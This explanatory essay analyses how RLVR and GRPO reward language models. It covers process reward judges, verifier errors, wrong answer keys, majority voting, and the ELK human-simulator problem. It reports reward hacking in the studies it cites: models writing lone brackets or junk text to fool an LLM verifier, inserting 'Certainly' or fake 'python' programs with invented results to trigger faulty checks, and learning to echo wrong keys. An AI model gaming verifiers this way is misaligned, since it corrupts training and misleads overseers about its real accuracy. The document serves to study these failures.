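Faulty reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, so a reward for right answers should discourage it on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this reply into a theorem about GRPO. Let *p* be the share of responses with sound reasoning, *s* the chance that a sound response gets the keyed answer, and *u* the chance that an unsound one does. In large groups, the average advantages are

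sound: (1 − p)(s − u)/σ  unsound: −p(s − u)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Sound reasoning gets a push upwards whenever *s* is greater than *u*.

With p = 0.3, s = 0.9 and u = 0.2, sound responses average about +1.00 and unsound ones about −0.43. But the 20% of unsound responses that reach the keyed answer each get +1.20, the same as a successful sound response, while the rest get −0.83.

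Having few answer options weakens the effect without reversing it. If a question has two options and unsound responses are right half the time, the average advantage of sound reasoning falls from +1.00 to +0.58, so guessing makes training less efficient.

Reliable shortcuts are a more serious problem. The theorem assigns a single success rate to all unsound reasoning, but a model can come to prefer one particular error. The halving error always gives the right answer on the kind of question it fits, so it does at least as well as the range formula and better than a triangle solution in which the model sometimes makes a mistake.

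The theorem also counts a response as sound only if its reasoning succeeds. Training can make a model more likely to look for a rule about the trains, but it can't ensure that the model finds one. GPT-5 nano found a real rule on only 3% of the hardest tasks, whereas an accurate list always passes a check of the labels. On such tasks, a list is more likely to be rewarded than an honest attempt, which is consistent with shortcuts being concentrated on hard problems. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers, and suggest correcting such biases with human feedback or better examples.

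To test their account, they used CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), a stricter version of pass@k. It is the share of questions for which at least one of *K* responses has both an answer that matches the key and accurate, complete reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each response's reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its hardest decisions by hand.

One study compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version of it trained by DAPO, a public RLVR recipe. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on pass@k as the number of attempts grew. It stayed behind on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning, even with 1,024 attempts, because it had often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The difference was much less clear on two other sets of mathematics problems, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva,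 which contains many physics questions.

The clear gains thus come from 60 competition problems. Because the measure requires complete reasoning, some of the improvement could come from writing solutions out more fully. The gains still weaken the case against RLVR somewhat, since a base model that matches an RLVR-trained model on pass@k may do so partly through faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. That explanation is less convincing on easier problems, where Yue and colleagues found at least one sound base-model solution to nearly every question they checked.

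The researchers also followed a training run, in which the share of accepted responses with sound reasoning rose steadily. But after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, and a substantial fraction of those correct responses still contained flawed reasoning. Outcome-only GRPO can do little to remove these flaws, because a group of responses produces no update when every answer is correct.

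### Judging the steps

A process reward could penalize a faulty step when the outcome reward no longer can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a typical design. A trained model estimates the probability *q* that a step is correct, given the question and the earlier steps, and the step's reward is log *q*. A step rated 0.9 scores about −0.11, and one rated 0.1 scores about −2.30. Ideally, the final "halve the angle" step would get the lower score, whatever the answer key contains.

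The idea of checking steps predates the current wave of RLVR. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers in school word problems. Both gave similar accuracy on final answers, but getting the steps right required feedback on steps or a model trained to imitate that feedback. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used human labels to train a model to judge individual steps in competition mathematics. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits them with showing that supervising steps can be highly effective in mathematics.

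However, current learned judges often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). One reason is that even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first serious error, so the training labels are mostly positive. Some labels are also wrong. Gupta and Joshi put the error rate at about 20% in PRM800K, the set of step labels from Lightman and colleagues' work.

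Training against such a judge can teach a model to repeat whatever the judge wrongly rewards. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the product of the judge's step scores as the only reward. It got 31% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 71% after ordinary GRPO. On a set of hard problems, the judge's scores rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed almost flat. A 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way lost very little accuracy, so the damage isn't inevitable. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, 43% of the gain in a step judge's reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the responses, which suggests that much of the gain had come from style.

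### What a judge does to unfamiliar steps

Judges also reject valid steps, which is the greater danger for unusual methods. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a judge that gave a low score to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10, and a high score to the claim that 481 is prime, although 481 is 13 × 37.

That judge had learned from a common kind of automatic label. To label a step, a program has a model finish the solution from that step many times and records how often it reaches the reference answer. The label therefore depends on how well the model can continue from the step, as well as on whether the step is valid. Suppose the model finishes correctly 80% of the time after writing the range formula and 10% of the time after drawing the velocity triangle. The two opening steps get labels of 0.8 and 0.1, although both are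 sound. A judge trained on these labels would give the triangle a lower score because the model is less familiar with that method.

Multiplying the step scores can add to the problem by penalizing longer solutions. If the judge rates each of 20 steps 0.95, the product is only 0.36, even when the judge has no particular objection to the method. Agrawal and colleagues found that many solutions to hard problems got low scores despite reaching the right answer. Some may have deserved them, since a right answer doesn't prove that the steps were sound.

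An outcome-only reward gives the triangle full credit when it works, but a step judge can put it at a direct disadvantage even then. A low score from the judge, like a length penalty, would reduce the triangle's odds even at the optimum under a KL penalty. The size of this effect in practice is uncertain because these studies measured accuracy and the quality of the scores but did not count methods before and after training.

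### Combining the two rewards

Recent designs still check the final answer against a key, but limit what the judge can do. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) describes one that rewards sound thoughts and penalises faulty ones within an accepted solution. These rewards and penalties grow with the model's success rate on the question, so the judge has the most influence where the answers already pass and GRPO no longer provides a training signal. In a rejected solution, the design penalises only thoughts tied to the wrong answer, so that it doesn't discourage promising ideas the model hasn't fully explored. This design could correct the halving error, but it would also penalise the triangle if the judge mistook it for an error.

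VeriGate uses the judge only when every answer in a group fails. When some pass and others fail, it applies ordinary GRPO. The judge therefore never penalizes an answer that passes, whether it came from an unusual but valid method or from faulty reasoning. The design addresses the shortage of rewards on hard questions more than it addresses bad reasoning behind right answers.

Its developers report average improvements over GRPO of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. These figures average the relative gains on six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. Much of the larger model's 12% comes from AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, or one more problem solved out of 30.

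A usable judge of the reasoning can be hard to find. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of many process rewards, including rule-based checks and scores from a language model, on two datasets and three model sizes. None helped, and the plausible-looking signals were specific to one kind of task.

Formal proof makes it possible to check reasoning without depending on familiarity. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given a set of premises. The model argues for each possibility separately, and Lean checks its proofs that the statement is true or false. If a proof is invalid, the model loses credit for that part of the response, even if its final answer is right.

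An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 93.7% accuracy on six benchmarks when trained with the separate rewards, compared with 92.7% when trained with GRPO. Translating the problems into Lean's language raised accuracy far more, from 80.7% to 90.0% for the untrained model. The separate rewards may have helped more than the one-point gain shows, because the proofs could improve without changing the answers.

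Lean accepts any valid proof of the translated statement, even one that is in no textbook. It could therefore reject the halving error and accept the velocity triangle, but only after someone had formalized the ball's motion and the triangle's geometry.

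## What happens when a correct answer disagrees with the key?

A correct answer can disagree with the key in four ways, which differ in what the model would have to do to earn the reward.

| Disagreement | Example | What would earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in another form | The key says 15° and the model answers π/12 radians | Writing the angle in degrees |
| Valid answer missing from the key | The key says 15° and the model answers 75° | Switching to 15°, which is also true |
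| Mistaken key | The key says 30° and the model answers 15° | Giving a false answer |
| Disputed or outdated key | Experts disagree, or new evidence has overturned the keyed answer | Giving the keyed answer, whatever the evidence |

A model that learns to write angles in degrees still reaches the same conclusions. If it stops answering 75° because the key leaves out that correct answer, its conclusions become narrower, but the answers it still gives are true. When the key is mistaken, training rewards the model for giving wrong answers.

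### Correct answers in the wrong form

Most verifiers in mathematics are rule-based programs that tidy up the model's answer and the key's, then test whether they are equal. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular verifiers on a strong reasoning model's responses to questions from four mathematics collections. The study used GPT-4o to judge which responses actually agreed with the key, and its judgments closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

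When the verifiers accepted an answer, they were right at least about 99% of the time. But each accepted, on average, only 86% to 93% of the correct answers, and one accepted only 78% on a set of harder problems. One verifier rejected a correct answer of 45° because the key gave the angle as π/4.

The same verifiers did much worse on WebInstruct-Verified, a collection that includes physics and finance, where they accepted only 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the collection's more varied and less structured answers. Their prompt told GPT-4o to compare each answer with the key and not to solve the question, so these rates cover only answers that mean the same as the key. Correct answers that disagree with the key, like the 75° lob, would add to the wrongful rejections.

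In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models check 226,000 mathematics responses that a rule-based verifier had marked wrong. Both models judged 87,000 of the responses, or 38.5%, to be correct. The most common cause of these rejections was ordinary language in the response or the key, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

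Of the responses the verifier rejected, 38% were correct. The paper's abstract misstates this as a share of all responses. As a share of rejections, the figure is compatible with Huang and colleagues' much lower rates. For example, if a model gets 900 of 1,000 responses right and the verifier accepts 93% of those, the verifier rejects 63 correct responses and the 100 wrong ones, so 39% of its rejections are mistakes.

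These mistakes do the most harm on hard questions, where correct responses are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters on 5,000 difficult problems. Early in training, the verifier marked every rollout wrong for about 50% of the problems, while the language-model judges did so for only 35%. On the roughly 15% where they differed, the model had solved the problem at least once, but GRPO made no update because every reward was zero.

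Better verifiers recover some of this loss. When Huang and colleagues had a language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. For a model trained on WebInstruct-Verified, a similar change raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 41.4% to 45.0%.

But a language model is also easier to fool. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one to check answers, and the model being trained on mathematics learned to get its answers marked correct by writing a single bracket or a long run of meaningless text. After science training with this verifier, the model scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

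### Incomplete and mistaken keys

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) wanted to train a model on false keys. They began with a dataset of answers that other researchers had labelled incorrect. The answers came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model. Of the 20 answers they sampled, 8 were correct but missing from the key.

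They then checked the whole dataset with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and a rule-based verifier, and removed 16.4% of it. GPT-5 Pro found that the original key was missing a valid answer on 9.0% of the questions. That rate is probably higher than in ordinary training data, because the dataset contained only questions on which the model's answer had seemed to differ from the key.

Answer keys are wrong much more often in some fields than in others. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a collection in which a model must turn a question about a database into an SQL query, and corrected errors in 372 of them (62%). Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong.

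Research-level science may be closer to the database questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 closed-ended questions that experts wrote at the frontier of their fields. Although it is a test rather than a training set, it gives an idea of how reliable expert keys are on very hard questions. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, audited its 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using a literature-search agent and outside experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed studies directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the other 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation. The exam's developers later did their own check and found a lower error rate, about 18%.

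The wrong answers in the key are partly due to hasty review. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. The selection process also contributed, because the developers wanted questions that current models would fail, and a model is usually marked wrong on a question whose key is wrong.

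Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answer keys. The models never match those keys, and they answer 70% of the other 950 questions correctly. Keeping only the questions the models fail leaves 285 with correct keys and all 50 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 15%. Anyone who picks training questions because models find them hard runs the same risk.

The audit compared the keys with published studies, so it couldn't detect an error that appears in both. A conflict with the studies also doesn't prove that a key is wrong, since the expert who wrote it may know something missing from them.

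The 20% that depend on interpretation are harder to repair, because there may be no agreed answer. If 60% of specialists favour one answer and the key records it, a model gets the highest reward by always giving that answer, even though a fair summary would report the disagreement. A key could accept several answers, or accept "unsettled", but only if its author knows the question is disputed.

### What a wrong key does to eight rollouts

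Suppose the person who wrote the key for the ball problem used the wrong range formula, v² sin θ / g, and got 30°. The model often makes the same mistake. Of eight rollouts, five answer 30°, two answer 15° and one gives a nonsensical 400°. The table compares the advantages that GRPO would compute with the right key and with the wrong one.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage if the key is 15° | Advantage if the key is 30° |
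|---|---|---|---|
| 30°, a common mistake | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 15°, the true answer | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| 400°, nonsense | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the verifier accepts a share *f* of the rollouts, each accepted rollout has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f) and each rejected one has −√(f/(1 − f)). With *f* = 5/8, these are +0.77 and −1.29. A correct answer that disagrees with the key gets the same negative advantage as a nonsensical one, and the penalty applies to the whole rollout, including its sound derivation.

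A wrong key therefore withholds reward from correct answers and makes one particular error more likely by rewarding the rollouts that match it. If the key had been a misprint such as 51°, none of the eight rollouts would have matched it, so every reward would have been zero and the model wouldn't have changed.

How much a model learns from a wrong key depends on how often it already makes the same mistake. In a group of eight rollouts, the advantages of the accepted ones add up to 8√(f(1 − f)), where f is the fraction of rollouts that give the keyed error. This total is about 2.6 if one rollout gives the error and 3.9 if five do. It is highest, at 4.0, when half do, and zero when none or all do. An error that the model makes once in a thousand responses would appear in fewer than 1% of such groups.

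The most damaging mistakes in answer keys are familiar ones, such as a common slip or a wrong answer that textbooks repeated for decades. People who write keys are also likely to make these mistakes, since people and models learn from many of the same texts.

A common way of choosing training questions makes this worse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses to each candidate question before training. They kept only questions where 1 to 15 responses matched the key, to drop those that would rarely produce an update. If some of the original keys were wrong, this filter would discard most of the misprints, which responses would rarely match, and keep the familiar mistakes, which the model sometimes makes too.

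### Why random errors do less harm

Much of the reassuring evidence about verifier errors comes from random ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a verifier by two rates: ρ₀, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and ρ₁, the chance that it rejects a right one. If these rates are the same for every question and every response, the expected reward is

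ρ₀ for a wrong answer, and 1 − ρ₁ for a right one.

On average, a right answer receives 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ more reward than a wrong one, where ρ₀ is the fraction of wrong answers the verifier accepts and ρ₁ is the fraction of right answers it rejects. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 25% of right ones, the difference is 0.70, compared with 1 under a perfect verifier. The reward still favours right answers, but less strongly, so we would expect the model to learn more slowly.

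Experiments partly support this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that right answers scored 0 and wrong answers 1. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower final accuracy if training has a fixed length or a KL penalty.

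The two rates are averages, so they can obscure individual questions on which the reward favors wrong answers. In the ball example with a key of 30°, the verifier rejects every right answer, so ρ₁ = 1. It accepts five of the six wrong ones, so ρ₀ is about 0.83. The difference in expected reward is therefore about −0.83, and training moves the model away from the right answer.

If one question in ten has a key like this, the other keys are perfect, and the model gives the same mix of right and wrong answers on every question, the average rates are ρ₀ = 0.083 and ρ₁ = 0.10. The overall difference is +0.82, which looks good.

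Cai and colleagues propose correcting for verifier errors by replacing the reward *R* with (R − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). With these average rates, the corrected reward on the ball question is 1.12 for 30° and −0.10 for 15°. The false answer still earns more because the correction treats every question the same way and has no information about which keys are wrong. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on the content of a response, and treat their rates as an approximation then.

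### Errors a model can avoid and errors it can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied verifier errors that follow a pattern. They trained two models, a Qwen3 and an OLMo3, to add and subtract long decimal numbers, and built specific faults into the verifier. Because these problems have exact answers, they could track the models' real accuracy throughout training.

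| Fault in the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers that use a common mathematical format | Delay, then nearly normal accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within a fixed percentage of the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

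Both models found ways to avoid the wrongful rejections. They stopped using the format that the verifier rejected. When it rejected English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model filled its responses with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to make errors. Both models could then learn arithmetic from the rewards.

Wrongful acceptances did more damage because the models learned to trigger them. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model's final accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect verifier, 64.3% with one that accepted any response starting with "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted any response containing "python". Starting with "Certainly" doesn't interfere with the arithmetic, but it guarantees the reward, so further training teaches the model little. To include "python", the model began writing imitation programs followed by invented results, and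 it lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. The original faulty verifier accepted some wrong answers that were too high and some that were too low. In one test, Egashira and colleagues made it accept only the high ones or only the low ones. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the results were worse, particularly for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided fault pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

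These findings help separate the four kinds of disagreement. A model can avoid the penalty on π/12 by writing 15°, but it can avoid the penalty on 75° only by dropping a true answer. If the key is mistakenly 30°, the model can't honestly avoid the penalty, however it writes the true answer, and it can exploit the mistake by answering 30°, which earns the reward every time. Unlike "Certainly", however, 30° earns nothing on questions with other keys, so a single wrong key should do more limited damage.

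When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate verifier on every tenth training step, in most cases accuracy no longer levelled off early. They had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse.

### Training on plausible mistakes

Earlier researchers trained the Qwen mathematics model on its own supposedly wrong answers and reported MATH-500 accuracy within five points of that achieved with correct keys. Zhu and Kang removed the answers that were in fact correct, then repeated the experiment with 12,769 problems, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per question.

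With every key wrong, the model scored lower than one trained on correct keys, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, which suggests that whatever it gained over the base model came from learning the expected format. On pass@k it beat the base model only at *k* = 1 and fell up to 6.1 points behind with more attempts, whereas training on correct keys improved pass@k.

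The training records fit the example of the eight rollouts. The average reward was 149% higher with the wrong keys, presumably because the model already tended to give the answers in those keys. The policy also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model earns rewards for its existing mistakes instead of searching for better reasoning.

Keys chosen at random did even more harm, leaving the model between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the base model. A key that no rollout matches should have no effect on training, so the harm probably comes from rollouts that match a random number by luck. GRPO gives a lone success such a large advantage that these few updates strongly reinforce text that has nothing to do with solving the problem.

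Changes to the algorithm didn't make up for bad keys. When half of the keys were wrong, several improved versions of GRPO, including a correction proposed by Cai and colleagues, did about as well as ordinary GRPO. They scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than GRPO trained with correct keys. Correcting the keys did help on the database questions from BIRD, whose original keys contained real human errors. Five models were 5 to 12 points more accurate when trained on the corrected keys than on the original ones.

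Rahman and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from a similar test in mathematics, science (physics, chemistry and biology) and graph puzzles. For some questions, they replaced the key with the wrong answer the model gave most often.

| Models and subject | Effect of wrong keys |
|---|---|
| Most models, all subjects | Close to training on correct keys with up to 30% wrong |
| Qwen, mathematics and science | Still improves with up to 70% wrong |
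| Qwen, graph puzzles | Clearly worse from 50% wrong |
| Llama, mathematics and science | Clearly worse from 50% wrong |

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, too, the loss was only 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, and it rose gradually to 9.8 points when all of them were wrong.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the differences between models to what each had learned before RLVR. The Qwen models had seen much more mathematics, and their written mathematical reasoning supported their answers more often. Llama's average reward in mathematics was nearly the same no matter how many keys were wrong, so it was apparently learning false answers as easily as true ones.

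The researchers then tried to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model more robust by training it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuning it on worked reasoning. When they applied RLVR with 70% of the keys wrong, the model improved, which it had not done with the fine-tuning alone. A model with a good grasp of a subject can evidently resist many wrong keys, but this is less reassuring at the frontier of a science, where models have seen less relevant text.

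Both experiments scattered the errors over unrelated questions, which may explain part of the tolerance, because correct keys reward methods that work on many questions, while random mistakes have no method in common. Keys that are wrong for a shared reason could be more harmful. If every question about thrown objects had a key calculated without the 2 in sin 2θ, the wrong formula would earn the reward on all of them. An outdated theory could affect a field's keys in the same way. In these studies, Egashira and colleagues' one-sided fault comes closest to testing a consistent error, and it did more damage than a fault that allowed errors in both directions.

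### When the majority writes the key

Some training uses no written key. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers a question many times, and the training program treats its most common answer as the key. The reward then measures agreement with that answer, which makes this an extreme case of rewarding popular conclusions.

The method can still work well. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500 and from 7.7% to 15.8% on AIME 2024. The majority doesn't need to be right every time for the method to work. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because even when the majority was wrong, most other wrong answers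 didn't match it and so correctly received no reward.

This depends on the mistakes being scattered. If two of eight rollouts answer 30°, one answers 15° and the other five give five different wrong answers, the majority key is 30°, but five of the eight rewards are still correct. In the earlier example, where five rollouts answered 30°, only the nonsense answer gets the correct reward. Each update then makes 30° more common and the next vote more lopsided. Liao and colleagues call this "false-popular mode collapse" and find that wrong majorities are much more frequent on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi cite rates of 26% on MATH-500 and 73% on AIME 2024.

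Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting helped only their mathematics-specialised models. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after about 500 steps as its responses converged on a single output.

One precaution is to ignore weak majorities. Yan and colleagues point out that these have an outsized effect in GRPO, because when few rollouts are accepted, each accepted one gets a large advantage. They reward the most common answer only if it makes up at least 37.5% of the responses and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. With the smaller of their two sampling budgets, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 16.8% to 26.9% on AIME 2025 but hardly changed on MATH-500.

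The rule would stop training from rewarding 30° when only two of eight rollouts gave it. It would not help when five did, since 30° would then have 62.5% of the responses and a lead of 37.5 points. Requiring stronger agreement filters out uncertain answers, but not the model's confident mistakes.

Liao and colleagues use outside evidence instead. A language model turns each response's reasoning into a short program, and if running the program confirms the answer, that response gets extra votes. In the ball example, the two correct responses would outvote the five wrong ones if each correct response counted for three votes. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 20.8%, but on MATH-500 only from 73.0% to 74.6%. The method needs answers that a program can check and programs that don't repeat the response's error. A program that calculated the range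 with the wrong formula would confirm 30°.

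## Does penalising a conclusion also discourage the method behind it?

If the answer key for the ball problem wrongly lists 30°, GRPO lowers the probability of every response that reaches the correct answer of 15°, including the derivation in it. If this effect carries over to other questions, an answer key that repeats a field's mistakes could discourage the methods that would expose those mistakes.

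The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model uses the same method on many questions.
2. An update changes the model's general tendency to use a method, and not just the probability of one answer to one question.
3. Some other method, such as recalling what the textbooks teach, does reach the wrong key. (If none did, every rollout would fail and there would be no update.)
4. Training therefore scores a method by how often it agrees with the key, and a method that finds true answers the key rejects will lose ground on other questions too.

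There is evidence that training selects methods by their success rate. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) trained models on arithmetic puzzles and hard mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the answer key. They sorted the responses into patterns, such as checking each inequality straight away or all of them at the end. After training, the models favoured the patterns that most often led to a matching answer, while the success rate of a given pattern sometimes hardly changed. Many of these patterns are working habits rather than methods like algebra or geometry. The answer keys were also presumably right.

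The paper also proves that if each pattern's success rate *s* stays fixed, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the pattern's initial probability by exp(s/β) and then rescales. The theorem covers one question at a time. If many questions share one tendency (the second premise), the same formula applies with *s* averaged over them.

### A model with 1,000 questions

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a field's training set has 1,000 questions, and 50 of the answer keys (5%) repeat an accepted view that is false. The model can recall the accepted view on 600 questions, including 30 of the 50 with wrong keys. It can also reason from evidence on any question, and when that reasoning goes wrong, its answer never matches a wrong key.

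| Policy | Answers that match the key | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 600 | 570 |
| Reasoning only, 80% accurate | 760 | 800 |
| Recall where possible, otherwise reasoning, 80% accurate | 904 | 890 |
| Reasoning only, perfect | 950 | 1,000 |
| Recall where possible, otherwise reasoning, perfect | 980 | 970 |

Recall matches the key on all 600 questions, including the 30 where both are wrong. Reasoning with 80% accuracy matches 760 of the 950 right keys. The combined policy matches 600 keys by recall and 304 by reasoning (80% of the 380 right keys among the other questions), for a total of 904.

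At 80% accuracy, reasoning alone scores 144 points less than the combined policy. Only 30 of those points are lost to wrong answer keys, and the other 114 are lost to mistakes on questions where the accepted view is right. The combined policy also gives more true answers, so it would be sensible for a model to learn to prefer recall.

The accepted view is right on 95% of the recallable questions, so the policy that earns the most reward differs from the one that gives the most true answers only when reasoning is more than 95% accurate on those questions. With perfect reasoning, the combined policy gives 30 fewer true answers but scores 30 more, entirely because of the wrong keys among the recallable questions. Wrong keys therefore distort the choice of method most for a model that reasons well enough to correct the field's errors.

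GRPO can amplify a small difference in pass rate between two methods. Suppose that on each of 600 recallable questions, four of eight rollouts use recall and four use perfect reasoning. On the 570 questions with correct answer keys, all eight rollouts pass, so every advantage is zero and there is no update. On the 30 with wrong keys, the recalled answers match the key and each gets an advantage of +1, while each reasoned answer gets −1. Every update on the recallable questions therefore favours recall, even though reasoning gives the right answer on all 600.

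The optimum under a KL penalty also favours recall. Recall succeeds on 100% of the recallable questions and perfect reasoning on 95%, so the odds of recall over reasoning rise by a factor of exp(0.05/β), which is about 2.7 for β = 0.05 and about 150 for β = 0.01. Chen, Li and Zou give 0.001 as a typical value. At that value the optimum is almost entirely recall, though a training run of ordinary length may stop well before reaching it.

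### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the model can choose a different method for each question. If it had to use one method throughout, reasoning would beat recall by 760 to 600, or by 950 to 600 if the reasoning were perfect. In the GRPO example, training on the 380 other questions with correct keys would reward reasoning and penalise failed attempts at recall, which would easily outweigh the effect of the 30 wrong keys.

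At the other extreme, a model might learn separately which method to use on each question. It would then switch to recall on the 30 questions with wrong keys and have no reason to change on the rest. The argument is strongest between these extremes, where the model learns one habit for all the recallable questions, as the second premise requires.

The example also assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the field's. If all its mistakes on questions where the key is wrong matched the key, reasoning with 80% accuracy would score 770 instead of 760. That changes the total only slightly, but on those questions the model would be rewarded only when its reasoning led to a wrong answer.

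Reasoning may also be more accurate on recallable questions than on the others. If its accuracy were 95% and 57.5% respectively, its total would still be 760, but the combined policy's lead would shrink from 144 to 58.5. If all 50 wrong keys were on recallable questions, which is plausible for errors that a field repeats often, the gap under perfect reasoning would grow from 30 to 50.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the key

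*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a similar problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A second component, the reporter, learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and people supply the training answers after watching the video.

Two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. The "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out about the room into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They agree as long as the person is right. If a thief fools the camera, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

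Christiano and colleagues point out that if the people who label the data ever make a mistake, the simulator scores better in training because it copies the mistake. The same is true of the 1,000 questions, where a model that could predict exactly what each key's writer would put down would score 1,000 and one that always told the truth would score 950.

Removing the wrong answer keys solves only part of the problem. The researchers consider training only on questions that people can answer with confidence. The two reporters then give identical answers in training, so the reward doesn't favour either. Similarly, if the 50 bad questions were dropped from the example, perfect reasoning and the combined policy would both score 950. Training would no longer penalise telling the truth, but the model could still end up with whichever habit was easier to learn.

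*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up on proposed solutions, considers cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers varied more. But a reporter could earn this reward by picking at random among the situations a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would vary more without being more honest, so rewarding varied conclusions doesn't by itself favour true ones.

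The comparison with RLVR has limits. Christiano and colleagues look for any conceivable way a training strategy could fail, without estimating how likely each failure is. Their reporter also learns directly from people's answers, whereas an RLVR model is not trained on the answer key and can only be rewarded for answers it happens to sample.

### Does narrowing spread to other questions?

The second premise is that training on some questions changes behaviour on others. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, tested this using questions that a model had never solved. GRPO gets no signal from the reward on such questions, so if training on other questions had no effect on them, the model should keep answering them as its base model does.

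Researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion on competition mathematics, and counted the different final answers to each question over the whole of training. They then drew the same number of samples from the base models. On questions that were still unsolved, the trained models had produced fewer different answers than the base models. The trained models had also solved fewer of the training questions in total.

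This is good evidence that narrowing spreads, but Song and colleagues measured conclusions, not methods. A model that makes fewer careless slips could give fewer distinct wrong answers while using as many methods as before. The unsolved questions also weren't exactly the same for the trained and base models.

The proposed remedy also acts on conclusions, by adding a bonus that shrinks as the model repeats an answer to the same question. In one version, an answer gets a positive signal until the model has given it four times, and a negative one after that. A true answer missing from the key would get some help at first, but would soon get neither the reward nor the bonus.

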